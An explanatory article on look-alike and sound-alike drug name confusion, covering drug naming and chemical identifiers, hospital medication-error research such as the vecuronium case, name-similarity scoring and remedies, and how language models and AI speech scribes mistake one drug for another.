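# Look-alike and sound-alike name confusion when language models handle drugs and chemicals

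## How drugs and chemicals are named, and how a language model reads the names

Look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) names are names of different medicines that look or sound similar enough to be confused, such as antazoline and naphazoline. Both drugs are used in eye drops, but antazoline is an antihistamine that relieves itching and other allergic symptoms, while naphazoline reduces redness by narrowing blood vessels. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text), confused the two when asked about antazoline and described naphazoline's mechanism instead. If a model made the same mistake while reordering antazoline for a clinic, the clinic could receive the wrong drug.

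Pharmacists and nurses mixed up drug names long before software did, and a language model can make the same mistakes. A model also has to recognize different names for the same substance, a task people mostly leave to databases. The same substance appears in the model's text under a common name, several systematic names, a text string representing its atoms and bonds, and several registry numbers.

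### Names that people choose

A generic name identifies a medicine's active substance, and no company owns it. The World Health Organization has run a system of international generic names since 1953, and national naming bodies now mostly use the same names. There are exceptions, such as the painkiller called paracetamol in most of the world and acetaminophen in the United States.

Many generic names contain an affix, a standard part that indicates the drug's class. For example, the beta blockers propranolol and atenolol end in -olol, and the benzodiazepines diazepam and lorazepam end in -azepam. Naming bodies call this part the stem, but Mo and colleagues use "stem" for the rest of the name, so they divide ampicillin into the stem ampi- and the affix -cillin. They worked from the American Medical Association's list of 655 affixes.

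A doctor can guess roughly what an unfamiliar drug does from the affix at the end of its name. But affixes also contribute to confusion because they make the names of related drugs similar by design, so only a few letters at the front distinguish lorazepam from diazepam.

Companies choose brand names for their products, so one substance can have many. The antidepressant citalopram, for example, is sold as Celexa, Celapram and Citrol. A brand-name product can also contain several substances, such as Bactrim, which combines the antibacterials trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole. The World Health Organization asks companies not to derive trademarks from generic names or to include the parts of those names that mark a drug's class.

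Aspirin doesn't fit these naming patterns neatly. Bayer introduced the word as a brand name in 1899, then lost or sold the rights to it in many countries, where it became a generic name. Elsewhere the generic name is acetylsalicylic acid. The word "aspirin" also has no affix that marks a drug class, because -in was just a common ending for drug names at the end of the nineteenth century.

### Names and codes for the molecule

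An IUPAC name describes a molecule's structure by the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. Aspirin's is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, which means a benzoic acid molecule with an acetyloxy group at position 2 of its ring. Changing the 2 to a 4 gives the name of a different compound, with the same atoms in a different arrangement. Names that differ much more can still refer to the same compound. For example, 2-(ethanoyloxy)benzoic acid is also aspirin.

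SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as one line of text. In the string on PubChemLite's *Aspirin* page, `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, the letters are carbon and oxygen atoms, the equals signs are double bonds, the brackets enclose side branches, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. The reader infers the hydrogen atoms. A writer may start from any atom and take the branches in any order, so one molecule has many valid strings. The aspirin entry at NCATS, the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences, ends in `C(O)=O` where PubChemLite's string ends in `C(=O)O`. Another common string for aspirin begins at the other end of the acetyl group and writes the ring in lower case: `O=C(C)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`.

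An InChIKey avoids the problem of one compound having several SMILES strings. Software converts the structure into a standard description, the InChI, and condenses that into a 27-character code. PubChemLite and NCATS give different SMILES strings for aspirin but the same InChIKey. Nobody can read the structure from the key, but it works well for comparing compounds and looking them up.

The Chemical Abstracts Service assigns a CAS number to each substance it registers. The last digit is a check against typing errors, and the rest is just a label. PubChem, a free chemical database from the US National Library of Medicine, has its own record numbers. Its search box accepts these along with common names, CAS numbers, molecular formulas, SMILES and InChI (Kim, 2021, *Exploring Chemical Information in PubChem*).

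RxNorm, also from the National Library of Medicine, covers medicines as patients receive them. According to the *RxNorm Overview*, staff collect drug names from many sources, group the synonyms, and give each group a code. Groups that are within RxNorm's scope and clear enough also get a standard name made of ingredient, strength and dose form, such as "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet", code 198013. About 40% of the source names don't meet those conditions and get no standard name. More general entries also have codes. In *ValueSet valueset NSAIDS example*, a sample code list from FHIR, a standard that health-record systems use to exchange data, 1191 is aspirin alone and 1006995 is aspirin with aluminum hydroxide and caffeine.

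| Name or code | For aspirin | Computed or assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Generic name | aspirin, or acetylsalicylic acid | Assigned |
| Brand name | Bayer Aspirin, among others | Assigned |
| IUPAC name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid | Worked out from structure by rule |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, among others | Computed from structure |
| InChIKey | BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N | Computed from structure |
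| CAS number | 50-78-2 | Assigned |
| PubChem compound number | 2244 | Assigned |
| RxNorm code | 1191 (ingredient only) | Assigned |

The last column matters for language models. Anyone with the structure and the right software can check an InChIKey by recomputing it, but aspirin's CAS number, 50-78-2, can't be computed from its structure. A model that outputs this number has either memorized it in training, copied it from another source, or produced it by chance.

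### From letters to an answer

Before a language model processes a name, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. The model then works with a list of numbers for each token, not with the letters. *ChEmbed* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2025) reports that a widely used general tokenizer splits "acetaminophen" into ace, tam, ino, ph and en. The paper's own chemistry vocabulary splits it into acet, amino and phen, which are recognisable pieces of chemical names. Different models split names differently. *What do Large Language Models know about materials?* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma models hold more of the chemical elements' names as single tokens than the other models in its comparison.

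There is some general support for the idea that splitting names into tokens causes confusion between them. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models usually do better on a range of language tasks when the tokenizer leaves every word whole. The direct evidence from chemistry is weaker. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues trained search models with and without 900 extra chemistry tokens and tested them with 5,000 questions on 69,457 paragraphs of chemical literature. They used a score that is 1 if the right paragraph always comes first and one half if it always comes second. The ordinary tokenizer scored 0.879, and the three versions with chemistry tokens scored 0.869, 0.878 and 0.882. However, a model could do well on this test without being able to tell two similar drug names apart. In a more relevant study, Mo and colleagues measured how much a model's understanding of a drug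 depends on the affix alone, and found no significant link with how the tokenizer had split the name.

An embedding is also a list of numbers, but it represents a whole text, be it a name, a question or a paragraph. Training arranges the lists so that similar texts lie close together. The models of Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues use 768 numbers per text. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

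cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The value is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The value that counts as close depends on the model. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues started with a general-purpose model in which two passages of chemical literature had an average cosine of 0.570. After they trained it on chemistry, the average was 0.030. A similarity of 0.5 would therefore be below average in the original model but far above average in the trained one.

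Nearest-neighbour retrieval returns the stored entry whose embedding is closest to that of the query, even when the collection does not contain the substance. Drugs of the same class may well have similar embeddings, because people write about them in much the same terms. This helps in a search by topic, but a search for one particular drug can return a different drug of the same class.

When a model answers from memory, using patterns it learned in training, its answer depends on which name the user typed. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven models what each of 896 approved drugs is for, using the common name, the IUPAC name and the SMILES string in turn. The largest model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, was right 43.5% of the time with the common name and 0.9% with SMILES. These are not the strongest models of 2026, and the exact figures may not carry over to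 newer ones.

A system can instead fetch relevant passages and give them to the model before it answers. The model then relies less on its memory, but this helps only if the passages are about the right substance. Even an accurate leaflet on naphazoline doesn't help with a question about antazoline.

The third route is a tool, a separate program that the model queries and whose output it uses. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this for compounds in research papers. If a paper gave an IUPAC name, the pipeline passed it to OPSIN, which converts such names into SMILES and InChIKeys by rule. If not, it searched PubChem by name and accepted a result only when the name, after formatting differences were removed, exactly matched a listed synonym. It also recorded where each structure came from. A rule-based converter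 does not substitute a better-known drug for the one named, as a model working from memory can. But if the model has already mistaken the drug and passes on the wrong name, the converter returns a correct structure for the wrong substance.

### Four kinds of error

The antazoline answer is an example of a wrong-substance error. This kind of error can be hard to spot because the details that follow it may all be consistent. A system that has mistaken antazoline for naphazoline can retrieve naphazoline's correct CAS number, structure and uses, and checking these against one another will not reveal the mistake. It can be found only by comparing the answer with the original request.

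A system may also find the right substance in the wrong form, meaning the wrong salt, hydrate, stereoisomer (a version with the same bonds but a different arrangement in space) or formulation. For example, lysine acetylsalicylate is a more soluble salt of aspirin used for injection, with its own CAS number and InChIKey. Its molar mass is 326.3 grams per mole, compared with 180.2 for aspirin, so 500 mg of the salt contains about 276 mg of aspirin. Replacing aspirin with the same weight of the salt therefore gives little more than half the intended dose.

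When an identifier is mismatched, the name and code are both real but belong to different substances. In "Aspirin, PubChem compound 3961", for example, the number belongs to losartan, a medicine for high blood pressure. A check could find this contradiction, but models are poor at noticing it unaided. Saadi and Wang found that they often accept a SMILES string and a name that don't match, especially when the two molecules are similar.

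A language model may invent an identifier that belongs to no substance. For example, it might give aspirin's CAS number as 50-78-3, which has the right format but cannot be valid because the check digit is wrong. Other invented numbers pass the check-digit test, and only a search of the registry shows that they have no entry.

One of these errors can become another as an order moves through a system. If an order lists "aspirin" with the code 3961, a person may read the name while the stock software reads the code and picks the wrong substance. An invented code can also lead to the wrong substance if the software offers the nearest match when a search fails.

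### When the model acts on the name

When a chatbot only answers questions, a person decides what to do next. A pharmacist who asks about an antihistamine and reads about narrowing blood vessels has a fair chance of noticing the mix-up. A patient is less likely to notice, and the chatbot's wording will give little warning. Mo and colleagues found that when models treated made-up drugs as real, most of the responses expressed no doubt.

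An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using a tool to carry out each step and the result to choose the next. If it orders supplies, it turns its first interpretation of a name into a product code, and later steps are likely to use that code without checking it. When an agent that dispenses drugs misreads a name, the patient gets the wrong drug. If it calculates doses, the arithmetic can be correct and the amount still wrong for the drug in the syringe. An agent may also save a misreading and reuse it for every later order.

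An agent with tools can look up a name in a database before it acts, which a chatbot without tools cannot do. Whether the lookup prevents a mistake depends on how the agent uses the result. A person who searches PubChem for losartan sees the suggested best match above the other hits and can open the record to check what it describes. An agent whose program just takes the first record number skips this check, and the order may already have gone out by the time someone reads a label.

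## What medicine learned from drug names that look or sound alike

People also pick the first record on a list without checking it. In 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee selected the wrong drug this way at a drug cabinet, and the patient died. The two drug names are not very similar, but the cabinet's software contributed heavily to the mix-up.

### The vecuronium case

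A physician ordered 2 mg of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, for a claustrophobic patient who was due to have a PET scan. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a site that reviews medical accidents, the scanning staff asked a nurse from the neurological intensive care unit to give the drug. She couldn't find Versed in the patient's profile on an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled drug cupboard. She then used its override to search beyond the profile and typed "VE" while talking to a trainee about another task. She took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing.

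The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organization that collects reports of medication errors, describes the same steps. *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors*, from the patient-safety organization ECRI, adds that the nurse had not checked the drug's name and ignored or didn't notice warnings on the vial and the screen. Patient Safety Solutions reported that a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult in March 2022.

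ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* argues that the jury heard too little about the hospital's part in the death. The hospital's drug cabinet gave access to a paralyzing drug after someone typed just two letters. It couldn't search brand and generic names at the same time, and physicians could still order under Versed, a brand name discontinued in 2003. The radiology department had no barcode scanning.

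Vecuronium and Versed share their first two letters and little else, and midazolam, Versed's generic name, looks nothing like vecuronium. The names became easy to confuse because the dispensing cabinet required so few letters to search for a drug.

### Why people confuse names

A doctor can mishear a drug name, misread it, remember the wrong one, or click the wrong line in a menu. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) describes a family doctor who prescribed mercaptopurine, a cancer drug, for an infant who needed mercaptamine for a rare inherited disease that damages the kidneys. After a month the infant was short of all types of blood cell, but recovered fully.

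Much of the evidence on mishearing comes from a project that ran from 2003 to 2008. *Auditory Perception of Drug Names*, by Lambert, Dickey and colleagues, describes how 62 pharmacists, 74 physicians, 70 nurses and 43 lay people listened to 197 drug names and repeated what they heard. Nearly all the participants heard the names over a recording of 20 people talking. The researchers deliberately made the task hard so that they would have plenty of errors to study. Physicians got 16% of the names right when the voice was slightly quieter than the background and 50% when it was clearly louder.

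Most of the physicians' wrong answers were garbled versions of the right name, but in 1,408 cases (9.7% of all their responses) they named a different real drug. Where the researchers knew how often doctors prescribed that drug, 91% of these errors replaced the less common drug with the more common one. When one drug was more than about a thousand times as common as the other, nearly all the errors did so. The choice of names may explain part of this pattern, because the list included many rare drugs, and most drugs that a listener could mistake for a rare one are more common.

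Pharmacists identified more of the names correctly than nurses did (39% against 29%), but they also named a wrong real drug more often (14.6% of responses against 9.2%). A likely reason is that pharmacists know more drug names to substitute.

People choosing from a menu can select a rare drug when they meant a common one. Lambert, Abrams and colleagues (2017), in *TOP-MEDS CERT*, checked every order for cycloserine, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, in a Chicago hospital system over six and a half years. In 11 of the 16 orders, the prescriber had apparently meant cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. The order screen listed the two drugs next to each other, and prescribers ordered cyclosporine about 1,100 times as often. At that ratio, one slip in every 1,600 cyclosporine orders is enough to make most cycloserine orders wrong. Ten of the 11 errors were entries in lists of drugs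 patients already took, but one led to a new prescription, and the patient received cycloserine for four months.

### How often patients get the wrong drug

The usual estimate is about one wrong drug per 1,000 prescriptions. For pharmacies outside hospitals, it comes from studies in which observers checked what staff dispensed, including one of 50 pharmacies, and found an error rate of 0.13%. In their 2017 report, Lambert and colleagues apply this rate to the 3.9 billion prescriptions that US pharmacies dispensed in 2009 and get about 5 million wrong-drug errors a year. If 6.5% of those errors are clinically significant, about 325,000 people a year are at risk of harm. These totals are extrapolated from a small sample, and not every wrong-drug error involves a similar name.

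Voluntary reports give much lower counts. The same report cites a review of two large US databases that found 26,604 look-alike and sound-alike errors from 2003 to 2006, involving 3,170 pairs of names. Only 1.4% of the errors harmed a patient. Staff can report only the mistakes they notice, and they don't report all of those, so the databases are better for identifying which names people confuse than for estimating how often they confuse them.

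Other sources give name confusion as a share of all medication errors. Lambert and colleagues put it at one in six reported errors in their study of spoken names, while Bryan and colleagues say up to one in four. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Look-Alike Sound-Alike Drugs* (2023) repeats the 25% figure but warns that the true number is hard to know. These shares change when staff report more or fewer errors of other kinds, so they are a poor guide to the risk per prescription.

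### Scoring how similar two names are

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. Prednisone and prednisolone, two steroids that reduce inflammation, are two edits apart, because adding an *l* and an *o* to prednisone gives prednisolone. Two edits matter more in a short name than in a long one, so a common version of the score divides by the length of the longer name:

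similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of longer name) = 1 − 2/12 = 0.83

Another measure counts pairs of neighboring letters. Prednisone has nine: pr, re, ed, dn, ni, is, so, on and ne. Prednisolone has the same nine plus ol and lo, which makes 11. The score is twice the number of shared pairs, divided by the total number of pairs in the two names:

letter-pair score = (2 × 9) ÷ (9 + 11) = 18/20 = 0.90

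A variant called BI-SIM gives more weight to the beginning of a name, which is useful when a menu lists drugs alphabetically. It scores the similarity of cycloserine and cyclosporine at 0.83.

Phonetic measures turn each name into a sequence of speech sounds and compare the sequences. They can detect similarities that spelling partly hides, such as the one between the antibiotic endings -micin and -mycin. The conversion introduces some errors, and the program that Lambert and colleagues wrote for their listening project got 7.9% of individual sounds wrong. Lambert and colleagues also compared a range of measures with experts' judgments of which names people might confuse. The best single measure scored 0.0244 on a scale where higher is better, and a weighted mix of several scored 0.0255. Most measures did about equally well whether they compared spelling or sound.

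The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares drug names by both spelling and sound, using its Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) software. The program scores a pair of names from 0 to 100 on each, then averages the two scores. Its method, ALINE, aligns two names piece by piece and gives a smaller penalty for swapping related sounds, such as *b* and *p*, than unrelated ones. Karet (2023) explains in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* that the FDA treats 70 or more as high similarity, 55 to 69 as moderate and anything lower as low. The FDA derived these bands from brand names. They don't transfer to other measures, and software that searches a database by name needs its own cutoff.

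| Pair | Same drug? | Edits | Edit similarity | Letter-pair score | POCA score in Karet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prednisone / prednisolone | No | 2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 85 |
| cycloserine / cyclosporine | No | 2 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 88 |
| morphine / hydromorphone | No | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56 |
| metformin / metronidazole | No | 9 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 46 |
| vecuronium / Versed | No | 7 | 0.30 | 0.14 | Not given |
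| paracetamol / acetaminophen | Yes | 9 | 0.31 | 0.45 | Not given |

Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, but their edit similarity is only 0.31. Metformin, a diabetes drug, and metronidazole, an antibiotic, have the same score. Prednisone and prednisolone score far higher, though they are different drugs. A string measure can indicate that someone might mistake one name for another, but a list of synonyms is needed to establish whether two names refer to the same substance.

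### How well the scores predict mistakes

Bryan and colleagues collected all 7,987 international generic names that the World Health Organization recommended between 1952 and August 2012. Comparing every single-word name with every other would have taken over 50 million calculations, so they compared a random sample of 71 single-word names with all 7,111. This gave 504,881 pairs, of which 1,463 were four or fewer edits apart.

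A third of these close pairs shared an affix, and the proportion rose as the names became more alike, from 26% at four edits to 63% at three and 84% at two. The only two pairs a single edit apart also shared an affix. Affixes therefore account for many of the closest look-alikes. Fifteen of the 71 sampled names were within two edits of another name, but the study measured only spelling and did not check whether anyone had confused the names.

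Karet works for the United States Adopted Names program, which selects US generic names. She ran POCA on 95 pairs of generic names that people are known to have confused, taken from FDA and ISMP warning lists. Scores ranged from 46 for metformin and metronidazole to 90 for hydroxyprogesterone and medroxyprogesterone. The average was 69.5, just below the FDA's threshold of 70 for high similarity. Nearly half the pairs met that threshold, and 94% scored at least 55.

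This doesn't mean the score can pick out the pairs people will confuse. For 72% of the individual names, POCA found another marketed drug with a more similar name than the partner on the warning list. The average name had 11.2 high-similarity matches, and dopamine had 52. Karet did not score a comparison group of pairs that nobody had confused, so we can't tell from her results how many false alarms a given cutoff would cause. Morphine and hydromorphone score only 56, yet mix-ups between these painkillers have killed patients. Karet suggests that factors other than the names may contribute to these mix-ups, though she also notes that the pair scores 76 on spelling and only 36 on sound.

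Laboratory tests on people are more directly linked to real errors. Schroeder, Salomon and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive tests predict real-world errors*, used pairs of drug names to test the sight, hearing and short-term memory of 80 clinicians, pharmacy technicians and lay people. The results accounted for 37% of the variation in the pairs' error rates at one large pharmacy chain and 45% at a second.

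A regulator has to judge a new drug name against all existing names. *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates* (Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 77 names individually, rather than in pairs, on 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians. The participants saw, heard or had to remember each name under difficult conditions, then typed it and chose it from a menu. Each name's average error rate in these tests had a correlation of 0.50 (p < 0.0001) with its total error rate in a national US pharmacy chain.

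A correlation of 0.50 means that the laboratory results account for only about a quarter of the variation in the log-adjusted real error rates, though that is still useful for comparing candidate names. The real rates came from the chain's patient safety organization, so they probably miss some errors. The 2017 report by Lambert and colleagues gave weaker correlations, from 0.16 to 0.40, in what seems to be an earlier analysis of the same experiment.

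### How well the remedies work

Naming bodies try to keep confusing names off the market. Staff at the US program compare each proposed name with existing ones by eye, and since 2018 they have also used POCA. They consider the conflict if the score is 70 or more, and usually reject the name if it is 80 or more. Only 11% of the names in Karet's study date from 2000 or later. Better screening could explain this, but older names have also had longer to collect error reports. Screening has little effect on names already in use, and each new drug in a class still has to carry the class's affix. For example, the antibodies siplizumab, ruplizumab and teplizumab differ only in their first two letters.

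For drugs already on sale, ISMP keeps a list of names that people have confused. Pharmacies can store the listed drugs apart or put warnings on the shelves. But a list built from past errors will miss many pairs. Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, found that prescribers in one Chicago hospital system had confused 39 pairs, only three of which were on the most widely circulated list.

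ISMP and the FDA also recommend tall-man lettering, which capitalizes the parts of two names that differ, as in predniSONE and prednisoLONE. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (2018) includes a laboratory experiment with mock drug packs in which 20 people made errors 3% of the time with tall-man lettering and 7.8% without it. Another laboratory experiment, with 28 people, found a much smaller difference, 7.8% against 8.9%.

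Another experiment in the review tested 56 participants on pairs of names that were either similar or identical. Tall-man lettering cut errors on the similar pairs from 17.2% to 11.1%, but errors on the identical pairs rose from 19.6% to 22.3%. The capitals may have made people more likely to judge any two names different, which would explain part of the improvement. Galanter and colleagues knew of no published evidence that tall-man lettering had reduced errors in practice, and Karet still found no strong evidence nine years later.

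Requiring more letters in a search directly addresses the fault in the vecuronium case. KFF Health News described a 2019 error in which a nurse typed three letters and took out ketorolac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, instead of the anesthetic ketamine. A fourth letter would have separated them. ISMP's research suggests that five letters would prevent almost all such errors, because few cabinets hold two drugs with the same first five. This is a forecast, not a trial result, and it depends on which drugs a cabinet holds. Cycloserine and cyclosporine share their first six letters, and prednisone and prednisolone share their first eight. Daily Nurse quotes a user who found the extra typing a nuisance and had trouble spelling some names at first, but thought it was safer.

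A menu can still list the wrong drug next to the right one. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?* describes a UK safety alert from November 2025 about staff who recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different medicine. A patient with a dangerous penicillin allergy could then receive penicillin.

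Barcode scanning has the best evidence among the remedies that Galanter and colleagues discuss. A nurse scans the drug at the bedside, and software compares it with the order. A scan could have caught the vecuronium, because the order was for Versed. Scanning can't catch a mistake in the order itself, because if the prescriber chose cycloserine by mistake and the pharmacy sent it, the codes match.

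Comparing the order with the patient's diagnosis can catch that kind of mistake. In the hospital system that Galanter and colleagues studied, an alert appeared when a prescriber ordered certain drugs and the patient's record listed no condition that the drug treats. For example, an order for metformin triggered an alert if the record didn't list diabetes. The prescriber could add a diagnosis, ignore the alert or cancel the order. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the prescriber abandoned the order and ordered a similarly named drug for the same patient within five minutes. Two clinicians also had to find no plausible reason for the first drug.

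The 127,458 alerts caught 176 errors, or 1.4 per 1,000 alerts. But 100 of these errors were mix-ups between fluticasone and fluticasone nasal, two forms of one substance. Without them, the rate falls to about 0.6 per 1,000. The study couldn't include errors that prescribers failed to notice, so the share of all errors that the alerts caught is unknown. The hospital had introduced the alerts to keep its records of diagnoses complete. If their only purpose had been to catch errors, one for every 724 alerts would be a poor result.

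Adding name similarity makes this check more selective. In their 2017 report, Lambert and colleagues describe a program that flags an order when no diagnosis explains the drug but one does explain a drug with a similar name. It flagged 2,405 of 556,225 past orders. Clinicians reviewed 506 of these and found 60 real errors. The program had sorted the drug pairs into ten levels of name similarity. In the top four levels, 39 of 57 reviewed orders were errors, compared with 21 of 449 in the bottom six.

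### Which causes carry over to a language model

None of these studies tested a language model, so the following is inference. Similar spelling probably does cause trouble for models, but in a different way than for a tired person who misreads letters. Names with similar spellings can share tokens, which would fit the mix-up of antazoline and naphazoline. But an affix can also lead a model to guess a drug's use without confusing it with any particular drug.

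Common names may also displace rare ones. A listener who catches part of a name tends to fill in a familiar drug, and a model learns its predictions from text that mentions some drugs far more often than others. For a model, the relevant frequency would be how often a name appears in its training text, which may differ a lot from how often doctors prescribe the drug. Even for people, prescribing frequency is only a rough guide to familiarity. When Lambert and colleagues asked 148 people how familiar they found 250 drug names, the correlation with prescribing frequency was 0.38. A researcher could test whether models favor common names by asking about both drugs in many look-alike pairs and counting how often the model answers a question about the rarer drug with information about the more common one, and the reverse.

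Handwriting and packaging matter only when a model works from images, such as a photographed prescription or label. Models also don't get tired or distracted by a colleague. However, a model that misreads a name once may well misread it every time it meets the same wording, and a second copy of the model used to check the first may repeat the mistake, which is less likely when one nurse checks another.

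Some of the remedies also depend on how people read and type. Tall-man lettering draws a reader's attention to the letters that differ, but for a model the capitals may change how the tokenizer splits the name, with unknown effects. Longer search terms would help an agent only if it typed the right name. The diagnosis check is more likely to work because it uses information other than the name. If an agent orders cycloserine for a transplant patient who has no sign of tuberculosis, it has probably picked the wrong drug, whatever caused the mistake.

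## Taking in a name from speech, an abbreviation or a brand name

In a test of eight transcription systems, a researcher reading a surgical case report aloud said "esomeprazole 40 mg", and one system typed "Xarelto 40 mg" (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026, *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*). Esomeprazole reduces stomach acid, while Xarelto is a brand of rivaroxaban, which slows blood clotting. A language model working from that transcript would have had the wrong drug name, even if it had accurate information about both drugs.

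Abbreviations and brand names can cause the same confusion even when nothing is misheard. An abbreviation may stand for two substances, and a brand name identifies a drug only to a reader who knows the brand.

### How speech software picks a word

Speech recognition software weighs how well each possible word fits the sound against how likely the word is at that point in the sentence. The traditional way to write this is:

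chosen words = the *w* with the highest P(sound | *w*) × P(*w*)

The first factor is the probability of the recorded sound if the speaker said *w*. The second is the probability that the speaker would say *w* at all, which the software learns from large amounts of text or transcribed speech. Many newer systems learn both factors together in a single neural network, but a rare word is still at a disadvantage.

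That disadvantage can be large. Suppose a recognizer had learned the Chicago hospital system's ratio of about 1,100 cyclosporine orders to each cycloserine order, and a recording fitted cycloserine ten times as well as cyclosporine. The recognizer would still rate cyclosporine 110 times as likely. The surrounding words can reverse this, because a sentence about tuberculosis makes cycloserine much more likely, but a short request such as "reorder the cycloserine" has no such context.

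Speech recognition can also turn a rare drug name into ordinary words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes an AI scribe, a program that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, at a hospital in Amsterdam. It turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and the beta blocker nebivolol into the patient reporting "geen lol", or "no fun". A doctor would probably notice the first error, but the second is easier to miss because it could pass for a comment on the patient's mood, and the note no longer mentions the drug.

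Training a recognizer on medical vocabulary makes errors like these less likely, but it also adds drug names that the software can wrongly select, as happened with the pharmacists in the listening experiment.

### How often transcripts contain the wrong drug

The standard measure of transcription quality is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

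Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so one wrong drug name in a 300-word note adds only a third of a percentage point. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) showed a similar problem in dictation software tested on messages that mentioned people, products and apps. One system's accuracy was 9.7 percentage points lower on names than on other words, but names were so few that this added only about 0.2 points to its overall error rate.

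*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) scored medical terms separately, using a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. On 543 recordings of accented English, Whisper base.en, a small recognizer from OpenAI, had an error rate of 23.0% on all words and 30.8% on the medical terms. MedASR, a recognizer trained on physicians' dictation, had error rates of 17.9% and 18.6%. The method counts "insulin lispro" in place of "insulin glargine" as a complete miss, even though "insulin" is correct. But it gives a garbled name the same penalty as the name of a different real drug, which is a more dangerous error.

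O'Kane and colleagues had one of their team read 100 published case reports aloud in a controlled setting. Two reviewers then checked the eight systems' transcripts by hand for clinically significant errors, meaning those that changed the meaning in a way that was not obvious on reading and could affect the patient's care. The word error rates below are medians across the 100 transcripts.

| System | Error rate, clinical terms | Error rate, other words | Transcripts with a clinically significant error |
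|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 24.0% | 16.6% | 68% |
| Dragon Medical One | 10.7% | 14.6% | 68% |
| Tortus | 19.4% | 12.7% | 62% |
| Heidi Health | 5.7% | 5.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 19.4% | 9.6% | 53% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 13.1% | 10.0% | 48% |
| Whisper | 21.5% | 12.7% | 44% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 30% |

Dragon Medical One, a product built for medical dictation, made half as many errors on clinical terms as Whisper, yet more of its transcripts contained a significant error. One possible reason is that readers notice a garbled term more easily than a wrong term that is spelled correctly. Errors in medication names and doses made up 13% of significant errors but about 40% (21 of 53) of those that could have caused the most serious harm. The study counted names and doses together, so it gives no separate rate for wrong drugs.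 A clinic with background noise, several speakers and a range of accents would probably produce more errors than one person reading in a controlled setting.

Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, counted drug names separately. Pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines, and a scribe built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them up. The scribe got 363 of 372 medicine names right (98%) from video and 297 (80%) from audio alone. Most of the audio-only errors, including those in doses and other details, were omissions, which are safer than recording the wrong drug. Some information appeared only on the packaging, so a system without video couldn't have recorded it.

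Even with video, the scribe wrote down eight wrong medicine names, five of them involving products that combine two drugs. For example, it recorded dutasteride with tamsulosin, a treatment for an enlarged prostate, as solifenacin with tamsulosin, which also treats an overactive bladder. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model using video, so the audio-only result might improve with similar work.

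Speech software also transcribes rare terms less accurately in other tests. *MedAstra* (2026) tested easily confused medical terms, not only drugs. Ordinary transcripts got 71.6% of the terms right, but only 58.9% of the rare ones. The paper's method raised these figures to 89.6% and 81.9%. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier research, reports that systems almost never transcribed metoprolol succinate correctly. Metoprolol is a widely used heart medicine, so even common drug names can be difficult for speech software.

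There is less evidence from products in use. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), by Ontario's auditor general, examined how the province selected AI scribes. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, 12 of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The conversations were simulated and took place before Ontario doctors received the list of recommended scribes in 2024 (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The figure is the number of scribes that made such an error, not the share of prescriptions they got wrong, and the drugs' names may not have been similar.

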